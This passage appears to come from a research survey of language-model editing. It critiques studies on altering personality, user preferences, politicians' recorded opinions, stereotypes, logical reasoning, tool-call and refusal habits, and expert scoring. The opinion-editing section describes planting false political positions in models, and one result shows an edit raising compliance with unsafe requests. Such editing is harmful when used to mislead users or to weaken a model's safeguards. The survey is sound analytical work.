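| SERAC | 51.7 | – | 64.1 | – |
| Plain prompt | 35.3 | 68.5 | 38.4 | 34.5 |
| IKE | 45.8 | 72.0 | 47.4 | 39.3 |

MEND and SERAC had the best probability scores, but SERAC's text was too incoherent to evaluate, and MEND's was often incoherent too. Even after Mao and colleagues removed MEND's incoherent replies, the rest showed the right trait about as often as picking one of three traits at random would. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two prompting methods did much better.

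The probability score can miss this. Suppose the average log-probability per token of the neurotic replies stays at −3 after an edit, while that of the other replies falls from −3 to −5. The formula then gives $\sigma(2) \times 1 = 0.88$, a high score. But a log-probability of −3 is a probability of only about 5% per token. The score does not depend on which tokens share the other 95%, and if they are nonsense, the model will usually write nonsense.

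The winning scores were not very high either. Chance is 50%, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat neither trained method did clearly better than that.

### Shifting personality in every layer

*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (Ju, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests a whole-network approach that changes no weights. The researchers prompted 11 models to answer with one of Mao and colleagues' three traits and trained a probe at every layer to recognise the trait from the hidden state. Identifying one of three equally common traits takes $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ nats of information. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hidden states provided 0.42 nats in the lowest four layers and almost exactly 1.099 from layer 12 upwards.

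Ju and colleagues take this as evidence that models encode personality mainly in the middle and upper layers. But the prompt had already specified the trait, so the probes may have detected the instruction instead of a personality.

The same probes then steer the model as it writes. At each new token and each layer, the program checks whether the probe recognises the wanted trait. If it does not, the program adds the vector

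$$\Delta = \frac{\text{logit}(p) - b - w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

to the hidden state $h$. Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias for the wanted trait. This is the smallest change that makes the probe assign that trait the probability $p$.

Ju and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked for one trait while the edit aimed for another. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it turned agreeable replies neurotic in 45% of cases but neurotic replies agreeable in only 2%. On the Llama-3.1-8B base model, the figures were 49% and 3%. They suggest that changes between these two traits are difficult because the model represents them far apart. Distance alone cannot explain the gap between the two success rates, because it is the same in both directions.

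The average success rate on the base model was 44%, compared with 33% for IKE and 30% for MEND. MEND's average was also misleading, because on Llama-2-7B-Chat the method succeeded in 97% and 94% of cases when the target was extraversion and in none when the target was another trait. The classifier probably labelled most of the edited model's replies as extraverted, whichever trait the edit targeted.

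General ability declined only slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the MMLU score fell by at most 1.6 points, compared with more than five for MEND. Each answer took about three times as long, because the program checks every layer for every token.

It is hard to change a model's manner without changing the content of its answers, as one example shows. Asked for an extraverted view of Murano, the Venetian island of glassmakers, the unedited model praised the craftsmanship. After being steered towards neuroticism, the model wrote out sighs and shudders and repeated the word "gaudy" three times in a row, with little about the glassmaking. The edit had replaced one opinion with another, and the tone was closer to a caricature than to an ordinary anxious person.

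### Storing a user's preferences

Huang and colleagues used edits to personalise a model by storing facts about its user. After an edit, for example, the model should answer "cycling" to "What's my hobby?" Their test set, UPQA, also contains rephrasings, requests for product recommendations and indirect questions such as "What should I do this weekend?" ROME did well on the direct questions but failed to generalise to the other three kinds, while FT-M generalised better.

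Including synonyms in the edit, such as "pastime" for "hobby" and "biking" for "cycling", improved these results. Groups of three brought most of the benefit, and larger groups of up to nine added little. The improvement suggests that the original edit request was worded too narrowly.

Edited models also continued to take a preference into account after up to ten turns of unrelated dialogue. When the preference appeared only in the prompt, models took it into account less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn. This is an advantage over stating a preference once, but an application could also repeat the preference before every answer with little overhead.

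In another of their examples, the user has a severe peanut allergy and must avoid all foods containing peanuts, but the edit request reduces this to a subject, "restaurants", and a target, "peanut-free". The edited model may then recommend suitable restaurants in Thailand but still include peanuts in a recipe. It might also apply the restriction when the user asks about a restaurant for somebody else. The judge in the conversation test accepted any sign of the preference in the model's responses, so it would not penalise a model for mentioning the preference too often.

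Personal edits also need separate weights for each user. This takes little storage with ROME, whose change to one matrix consists of two vectors. For Llama-3-8B, the vectors contain 18,432 numbers in total and take about 37 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The server would still have to apply the right change for each user.

### Opinions and the evidence for them

Politicians' positions are easier to treat as facts than morals or personality are, because public records can confirm them. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) tested edits to such positions. Its benchmark, FOE, contains 2,178 opinions held by 261 US public figures on 19 types of issue. The records come from OnTheIssues, a website that tracks speeches and votes. Each edit reverses one recorded position, for example from opposing a policy to supporting it.

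They kept only opinions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct could already identify in a multiple-choice question, so an edit has to replace an existing answer, usually one that the unedited model also gives evidence for.

GPT-4.1 judged the replies and assigned each one a consistency score:

| Score | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No clear statement of the target position |
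| 1 | The target position, with no evidence, contradictory evidence or evidence without a proper source |
| 2 | The target position, followed by evidence that supports it |

The score measures whether a reply is consistent but not whether it is true. Every edit makes a false claim about someone's views, so any evidence supporting it would have to be invented. A score of 2 therefore indicates a more convincing falsehood. The score would be more useful for testing edits that correct real errors.

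Cao and colleagues tested eight methods, one edit at a time. ActAdd, CAA and BiPO use activation steering, and the other five change weights. The table below shows the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with percentages in the multiple-choice columns and consistency scores in the others. In the last two columns, the target is the original, correct position.

| Method | Direct question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, evidence first | When challenged | Same person, other issue | Other person, same issue |
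|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.04 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| ActAdd | 0.26 | 17.0 | 10.6 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| CAA | 0.25 | 52.2 | 14.1 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| BiPO | 0.54 | 7.4 | 13.1 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 81.7 | 9.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 60.6 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 57.4 | 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
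| ROME | 0.99 | 94.5 | 33.0 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

On direct questions, FT-M, LoRA, AdaLoRA and ROME all averaged about 1, though ROME's average on Mistral was somewhat higher, at 1.30. Cao and colleagues found that the edited models typically stated the new position without consistent evidence, so these averages do not mainly reflect an even mix of complete failures and complete successes. After a ROME edit about gun ownership, Llama repeated the target sentence and stopped. For the same request, Mistral stated the new position but then contradicted it by describing the politician's support for a ban on assault weapons.

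The old evidence matters more when the model has to discuss it before choosing an answer. With this requirement, ROME's success on multiple-choice questions fell from 95% to 33%, and LoRA's from 61% to 1%. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, which also requires the analysis to support the new position. Still, the results fit the earlier findings on belief depth, in which an edited model could repeat a new fact but not use it consistently.

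Edited models also had to respond to a user who insisted that the politician held the original position. Cao and colleagues report that the models tended to return to that position. This fits FT-M, whose score fell by half, but fits ROME, LoRA and AdaLoRA less well, as they lost only 0.08 to 0.14 points on Llama. Scores fell further when the user kept insisting.

The worst damage was to other opinions. After a ROME edit to one of a politician's positions, the average score for that politician's other positions fell from 1.73 to 0.08. Every reply that states the correct position scores at least 1, so at most 8% of the replies still stated it. The explanation is probably the same as for "is" and "is not". The politician's name usually comes before the issue, so an edit keyed to the name has the same effect at that point whatever issue follows.

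ROME did less harm to other politicians' positions on the same issue, possibly because their different names give them different keys. The score for these positions still fell from 1.74 to 0.75 on Llama, though Cao and colleagues call the effect relatively limited. FT-M, LoRA and AdaLoRA reduced both locality scores almost to zero. Models edited with these methods may have learned to give much the same reply to any question about a politician's views.

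FT-M had done better with ordinary facts in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where it was one of the two best methods at preserving unrelated answers. The questions in FOE are much more alike, since they all ask for somebody's position on an issue. This probably makes it harder to confine an edit to one of them. Cao and colleagues suggest that such widespread errors could help investigators detect tampering.

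## Changing habits such as stereotyping, reasoning and tool use

A habit such as stereotyping appears in responses to many inputs and in many different wordings, unlike a politician's recorded position. A model that stereotypes researchers as cold might do so in a story, a job reference or a joke.

### One example per behaviour

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, give the model one simple example of each behaviour and then test it only on text unlike that example. For instance, after an edit on the sentence "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", they test the model on a whole paragraph that leads up to the capital's name. This is harder than answering a paraphrase. Since natural text has no single correct continuation, they count an edit as successful if certain probabilities pass a threshold.

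| Behaviour | Example used for the edit | Condition for success in new text |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | The capital of Romania is Bucuresti | The capital gets at least 20% |
| Company heads | The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo | The name gets at least 5% |
| Newly prominent subjects | A paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | A related name gets at least 5% |
| Stereotypes | An aspect of researchers is coldhearted (to be made less likely) | The stereotyped word gets less than 0.1% |
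| Gender and jobs | "The nurse said", followed by "she" or "he" | Neither pronoun is more than 1.5 times as probable as the other |
| Grammar | The pilots screen (not "screens") incoming flight data | The correct verb form is at least 16 times as probable |

They also limit how far the edited model may drift from the original. If $p$ is the original model and $p'$ the edited one, the average loss on ordinary web text must satisfy

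$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[-\log p'(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)]} \le 1 + \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. If the original loss is 3, the middle setting allows it to rise to 3.0003. An average over ordinary text can miss damage to a narrow topic, so a further test uses inputs where the edit should not apply. After the edit about capitals, a paragraph on Japan's temples should still lead to Kyoto.

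Hewitt and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters at the middle drift limit. LoRA did best at nearly all sizes, and full fine-tuning did worst on average. They suggest that full fine-tuning cannot confine its changes, so it reaches the drift limit before it has learned much. Their LoRA adapters changed only feed-forward matrices in a band of middle layers, and they chose the width of the band by search. The method therefore falls between a localised edit and a whole-network edit.

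MEMIT did worse for a different reason. It needs a subject, and these examples do not specify one, so Hewitt and colleagues used the whole prompt instead. They then repeated the test on the largest model with the subject marked. The table shows the gain in success rate, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | MEMIT, whole prompt as subject | MEMIT, subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 |
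| Company heads | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Gender and jobs | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Grammar | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The large gain on gender surprised the researchers, but a request to change gender bias has much the same form as a request to change a fact. "Nurse" is the subject, and the balance between "she" and "he" is something the model has learned about it. A rule of grammar has no such subject, because the right verb form depends on how two words relate. No method meaningfully reduced stereotypes in the Pythia models or taught those models much about newly prominent subjects.

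LoRA's edits to gender also made the models worse at repeating the pronoun that a text had already used for someone. On GPT-J, full fine-tuning gained slightly more than LoRA at the loosest limit on drift (11.5 points versus 10.8), but LoRA gained more at the middle limit (6.1 points versus 2.3).

### Sense fine-tuning

Hewitt and colleagues got better results by editing a model designed for it. A Backpack is a language model that stores 16 vectors, called sense vectors, for every token in its vocabulary. A transformer decides how much weight each one receives, and the model predicts the next token from the weighted sum

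$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{tj\ell}\, c(x_j)_\ell.$$

Here $c(x_j)_\ell$ is the $\ell$-th sense vector of the token $x_j$, and $\alpha_{tj\ell}$ is its weight at position $t$. The model turns $h_t$ into word scores with a single matrix. Changing one sense vector therefore raises the scores of the same words in any sentence that uses this sense, in proportion to its weight.

For each example, sense fine-tuning trains only about ten vectors, choosing those that receive much more weight in the example than in general text. For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", these include vectors of "aur", a token within "Nauru". Training moves them towards the tokens of "Yaren". The model uses the same vectors when it processes a later paragraph about Nauru, however it is worded, which helps explain why the edit carries over to such text.

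The test used a Backpack with 170 million parameters. Gains are again in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Success before | Strictest limit: full fine-tuning | Strictest limit: sense fine-tuning | Loosest limit: full fine-tuning | Loosest limit: sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Company heads | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Newly prominent subjects | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
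| Stereotypes | 76.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Gender and jobs | 9.2 | −0.5 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| Grammar | 56.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| Average | 29.6 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

The main result is at the strictest limit, where the average gain was 4.8 points against 0.3, and LoRA gained 0.1. More than three quarters of the 4.8-point gain came from gender and grammar. Both involve choosing between two words, which suits a method that adjusts word scores directly. At the loosest limit, full fine-tuning did just as well on grammar.

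The edit that produced the 7.8-point gain on stereotypes also raised the model's loss on dictionary definitions of the same groups by about 14%, so it had weakened harmless associations too. At the strictest limit, this increase disappeared, along with most of the gain on stereotypes.

Ordinary transformers have no sense vectors, so to improve GPT-J, Hewitt and colleagues ran the small Backpack beside it and added the difference between the edited and unedited Backpack's log-probabilities to GPT-J's own. At the strictest limit, this raised success by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA on GPT-J, but LoRA did better at the two looser limits. The method changes no weights in GPT-J but needs a second model that divides text into the same tokens.

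### Balancing stereotypes with a trained editor

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove stereotypes with a trained editor based on MEND and MALMEN. Each request is a pair of sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". The editor learns to make the two equally probable. A second loss term discourages changes to the probability of a meaningless version that uses "fish" instead.

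The stereotype score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so the ideal is 50%. Changing the last feed-forward matrix in the last two blocks of Llama-3-8B moved the score for gender from 72.3% to 49.2%, for race from 65.0% to 53.5%, and for religion from 60.9% to 51.1%. Older methods mostly left the score above 60%.

The edited model also became worse at preferring meaningful words to meaningless ones, with scores falling by 10 to 13 points from between 91% and 96%. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ, but by less than two points on two other tests. This is more damage than the paper's claim of "little to no impact" on general capabilities suggests.

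A stereotype score of 50% is also easy to misread, because a model could reach it by choosing between the sentences at random or by strongly preferring the stereotype in half of the pairs and its opposite in the rest. The editor also made its changes from batches of test sentences, so the main scores appear to measure success on the same sentences used for the edits. Hewitt and colleagues found stereotypes hard to change, but their tests were more demanding.

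### Editing a pattern of reasoning

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, tried to correct one rule of inference at a time. They worked in propositional logic, which combines true or false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A reasoning pattern is a set of premises and a question in which letters stand for the statements. One of their patterns is:

> If A or B, then C. C is false. Is B true?

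The answer is "False", because if B were true, C would be true too. The test set, ContextHub, replaces the letters with nonsense words or with statements about real subjects. In one version, land that has undergone uplift or powerful erosion will have tall, steep mountains. The model is told that an area has no such mountains and must say whether powerful erosion shaped it. It can answer "True", "False" or, if the premises don't settle the question, "N/A".

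An edit uses one instance of a pattern. Generality is the share of the pattern's other instances that the edited model gets right, and locality is the share of the model's correct answers on other patterns that stay correct after the edit. With ordinary training, a higher learning rate improved generality and reduced locality.

To find out why, Lei and colleagues estimated which connections inside the network matter to each pattern. For a connection that carries the vector $v$, the estimate is

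$$\langle \nabla_v s,\; v' - v \rangle,$$

where $s$ is the log-probability of the right answer and $v'$ is what the connection carries when the question merely asks about a stated premise. They averaged this over ten instances and called the top 5% of connections the pattern's circuit. The more two circuits overlapped, the more an edit to one pattern tended to change accuracy on the other. The paper calls this the Circuit-Interference Law and describes the effect as proportional to the overlap, but the evidence is a negative correlation between circuit distance and interference.

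Their method, REdit, changes the circuits before making the edit. Let $w$ be the list of importance estimates for one group of instances, scaled to length one. Let $w^+$ be the list for another group with the same pattern, and let the $w_j$ be lists for other patterns. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,w \cdot w^+}}{e^{\,w \cdot w^+} + \sum_j e^{\,w \cdot w_j}}.$$

If the overlap is 0.8 within a pattern and 0.6 with one other pattern, the loss is 0.60. If training changes these overlaps to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37.

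The program takes five trial steps on each of two sampled comparisons and then moves the weights towards the average result, which should favour changes that help many patterns. One safeguard penalises changes to answers that were already right. Another halves the part of each step that would affect the model's loss on the current pattern. After 200 rounds, which would take a little over three hours on four GPUs, a short LoRA edit corrects the chosen pattern.

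These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each cell gives generality and then locality, in percent.

| Method | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60.7 / – | 53.2 / – | 45.1 / – |
| LoRA | 63.8 / 84.9 | 58.4 / 91.5 | 50.1 / 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 / 89.8 | 61.3 / 93.1 | 51.5 / 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 / 87.0 | 58.8 / 93.3 | 54.2 / 92.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 / 94.3 | 64.8 / 94.3 | 55.0 / 94.4 |

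REdit clearly beat plain LoRA on generality, by ten points on the easiest patterns and five on the hardest. Its lead over AlphaEdit on the hardest patterns was smaller than the reported margin of error. On Gemma-3-1B, REdit had the best generality at all three difficulty levels but the best locality only at the first.

Part of the gain may come from extra training. The reshaping stage uses correct answers to many instances, which the other editing methods do not receive, and it slightly raised accuracy even without an edit. A fairer comparison would train the other models on the same instances first. Still, when Lei and colleagues reshaped the circuits of only some patterns and tested the rest, results were better than without reshaping, so the benefit extended beyond the reshaped patterns.

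The generality score can also mislead because every instance of a pattern has the same answer. An edit that merely made the model say "False" more often would raise the score on a pattern whose answer is "False", and the locality test would catch this only where other patterns have a different answer.

These tasks are very different from everyday reasoning. The model must treat the premises as complete and true, and answer with a single label without working through the problem in writing. In the erosion example, a sensible person would dispute the premise, because erosion shapes plenty of land without tall mountains, but the model must accept it to be marked correct. Ordinary reasoning also involves finding the relevant facts, weighing uncertain evidence and noticing what is missing. REdit still led on questions about dates, with 57.6% generality against 50.8% for AlphaEdit. It also led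 on school mathematics problems, though every method did worse on these than on logic.

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) used edits to improve long written reasoning without targeting a particular reasoning pattern. Qwen3.8-27B answered 500 mathematics problems and then wrote programs that changed its own weights. A typical program compared a layer's activations on right and wrong answers and removed the direction in which they differed. No program could compute gradients. In each of five rounds, the best of eight proposed edits took effect if it improved accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems.

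Accuracy on those selection problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with no gain in the last round. On 500 problems not used in the process, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or about seven more correct answers. The second result is more reliable because picking the best of eight edits favours those that scored well by chance. Low-rank changes calculated without training can therefore help a strong model reason, though the gain so far is small.

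### A correction at the output layer

Some habits are decisions the model makes at the start of a reply, such as whether to call a tool. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that a single direction in the hidden states controls how readily a model calls tools but has little effect on which tool it picks.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, apply a similar idea at the very end of the network, where the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last hidden state $h$ into a score for every token. Their method, published in October 2026, starts from pairs of replies to the same prompt. One reply shows the unwanted habit, such as a needless tool call, and the other is a good answer. The program subtracts the good reply's final hidden states from the bad one's and finds up to eight directions in which these differences vary most. With those directions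 as the columns of $V$, the new scores are

$$z' = W_U\,(I - \alpha VV^\top)\,h.$$

The strength $\alpha$ determines how much of $h$ along those directions the program removes. At $\alpha = 1$ the program removes that component entirely, and above 1 it reverses the component's direction.

Suppose $h$ has two entries, a score for starting a tool call and a score for answering directly, and $V$ points along the first. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit turns $(3,2)$ into $(1.5,2)$, so the model answers directly. A prompt where the tool is more clearly needed might give $(5,2)$, which becomes $(2.5,2)$, and the model still makes the call. The size of the correction depends on the prompt, although $V$ and $\alpha$ stay fixed.

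HeadEdit doesn't change the stored weights. Its calculation is equivalent to temporarily adding a matrix of rank eight or less to $W_U$, and the experiments did this only for the first token of each reply. He and colleagues compared it with LoRA-DPO, which used the same pairs to train adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices across the network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | Unedited | HeadEdit | LoRA-DPO |
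|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Tool use, Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 | 54.9 | 54.0 |
| Tool use, Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2 | 67.0 | 61.6 |
| Refusals, Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| Refusals, Gemma-3-4B | 65.7 | 70.3 | 80.0 |
| Refusals, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.1 | 86.9 | 79.7 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 47.1 | 53.0 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-3-4B | 25.3 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7 | 49.4 | 61.0 |

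HeadEdit outperformed the unedited model in all nine cases and LoRA-DPO in five. LoRA-DPO did better on sycophancy with all three models, perhaps because holding to a correct answer depends on more than the first token. Adding HeadEdit to a model already trained with LoRA-DPO improved accuracy in six cases and lowered it in three.

The edits mostly preserved general ability. On Qwen3-4B, four of six scores on mathematics and science tests stayed within 1.1 points of the original model's, but the sycophancy edit lowered the mathematics score by 5.2 points.

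### Scoring both sides of a decision

A model that never calls a tool makes no needless tool calls, so He and colleagues also counted how often each model called a tool on tasks that needed one. They defined a task as needing a tool if the unedited model got it wrong without one. SADI-Head, an earlier method in the table below, amplifies selected attention heads at the end of the prompt.

| Model and method | Needless calls made | Needed calls made | Decision accuracy |
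|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unedited | 97.8 | 99.7 | 57.0 |
| HeadEdit | 52.9 | 80.9 | 66.1 |
| LoRA-DPO | 92.8 | 99.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unedited | 100.0 | 98.3 | 63.2 |
| HeadEdit | 68.3 | 86.6 | 67.0 |
| SADI-Head | 5.8 | 11.5 | 41.1 |

SADI-Head almost stopped Llama from using tools, which fixed the problem of needless calls but also removed nearly nine out of ten needed ones. DINM had the same flaw, since it blocked harmful prompts but also ruined answers to harmless ones.

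Even a score that counts both needless and missing tool calls depends on how it weighs them. The percentages for Qwen3-4B imply that, across 2,250 tasks, HeadEdit prevented about 440 needless calls but also about 240 needed ones. Accuracy weighs both errors equally, but a needless call mainly wastes time, while a missing one will probably lead to a wrong answer. A user who cares most about correct answers might therefore prefer the unedited model. The test can't show which model gives more correct answers, because it doesn't measure whether the model picks the right tool, fills in the right arguments or reaches the right answer.

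The refusal results are more convincing. With HeadEdit, Qwen3-4B answered 72.2% of harmless requests, up from 57.3%, and refused unsafe requests exactly as often as before. With LoRA-DPO, Llama answered 99.5% of harmless requests, but its compliance with unsafe ones rose from 31.8% to 58.5%.

In every example of the sycophancy test, the user is wrong and the model's or the reference answer is right. A model that never accepted a correction would therefore do very well, though it would be hard to work with. A balanced test would also include users who point out real mistakes.

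### An expert's way of judging

Professional judgement is the hardest habit to specify. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (May 2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as each of nine experts would. The proposals were based on patents, and the experts had rated them for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

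Lin and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit the model with a few of each expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. Averaged over the nine experts, accuracy was 16% for the unedited model, 27% with examples in the prompt, 29% with AlphaEdit and 33% with LoRA. AlphaEdit was more accurate than LoRA for five experts, but by at most five percentage points, while LoRA's largest lead was 26 points. They conclude that editing can make small adjustments when an expert's scores are already close to the model's, and that larger differences need fine-tuning.

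More edits did not help much. Average accuracy rose from 16.1% to 21.7% with one edit and to 25.4% with six, then fluctuated as more were added. The 29% average is higher than the accuracy at any single number of edits, which suggests that it uses the best number for each expert and somewhat overstates the method's performance.

The experts also described their criteria and explained some of their scores. Adding the criteria to the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, by up to 13 points, and adding the explanations as well did no better. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, and that answers written after the scoring may partly rationalise it. The editing method could also have caused the drop, since Slocum and colleagues had already found long descriptions hard to express as AlphaEdit edits. Lin and colleagues did not give the criteria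 to the fine-tuned or prompted models, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these possible causes.

The results also varied by the quality the experts were rating. Accuracy rose from 18% to as much as 45% on technical validity and from 20% to 41% on market size, but only from 1% to 7% on innovativeness. The paper attributes this to how far the proposal's text alone supports a rating, but market size depends heavily on outside knowledge, and accuracy on it still rose by 21 points. Alternatively, the edits may have taught the model which scores an expert tends to give, without teaching it how to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Comparing the edited model with a rule that always gives the expert's most common score would test this.

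When the experts rated some proposals again about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time. This figure is rough, since the percentages would fit a sample of as few as eight scores, but it suggests that no method could match an expert's exact scores very often. The experts' inconsistency does not explain the larger errors, because their scores never changed by more than one point, while 42% of the edited model's scores were at least two points off.
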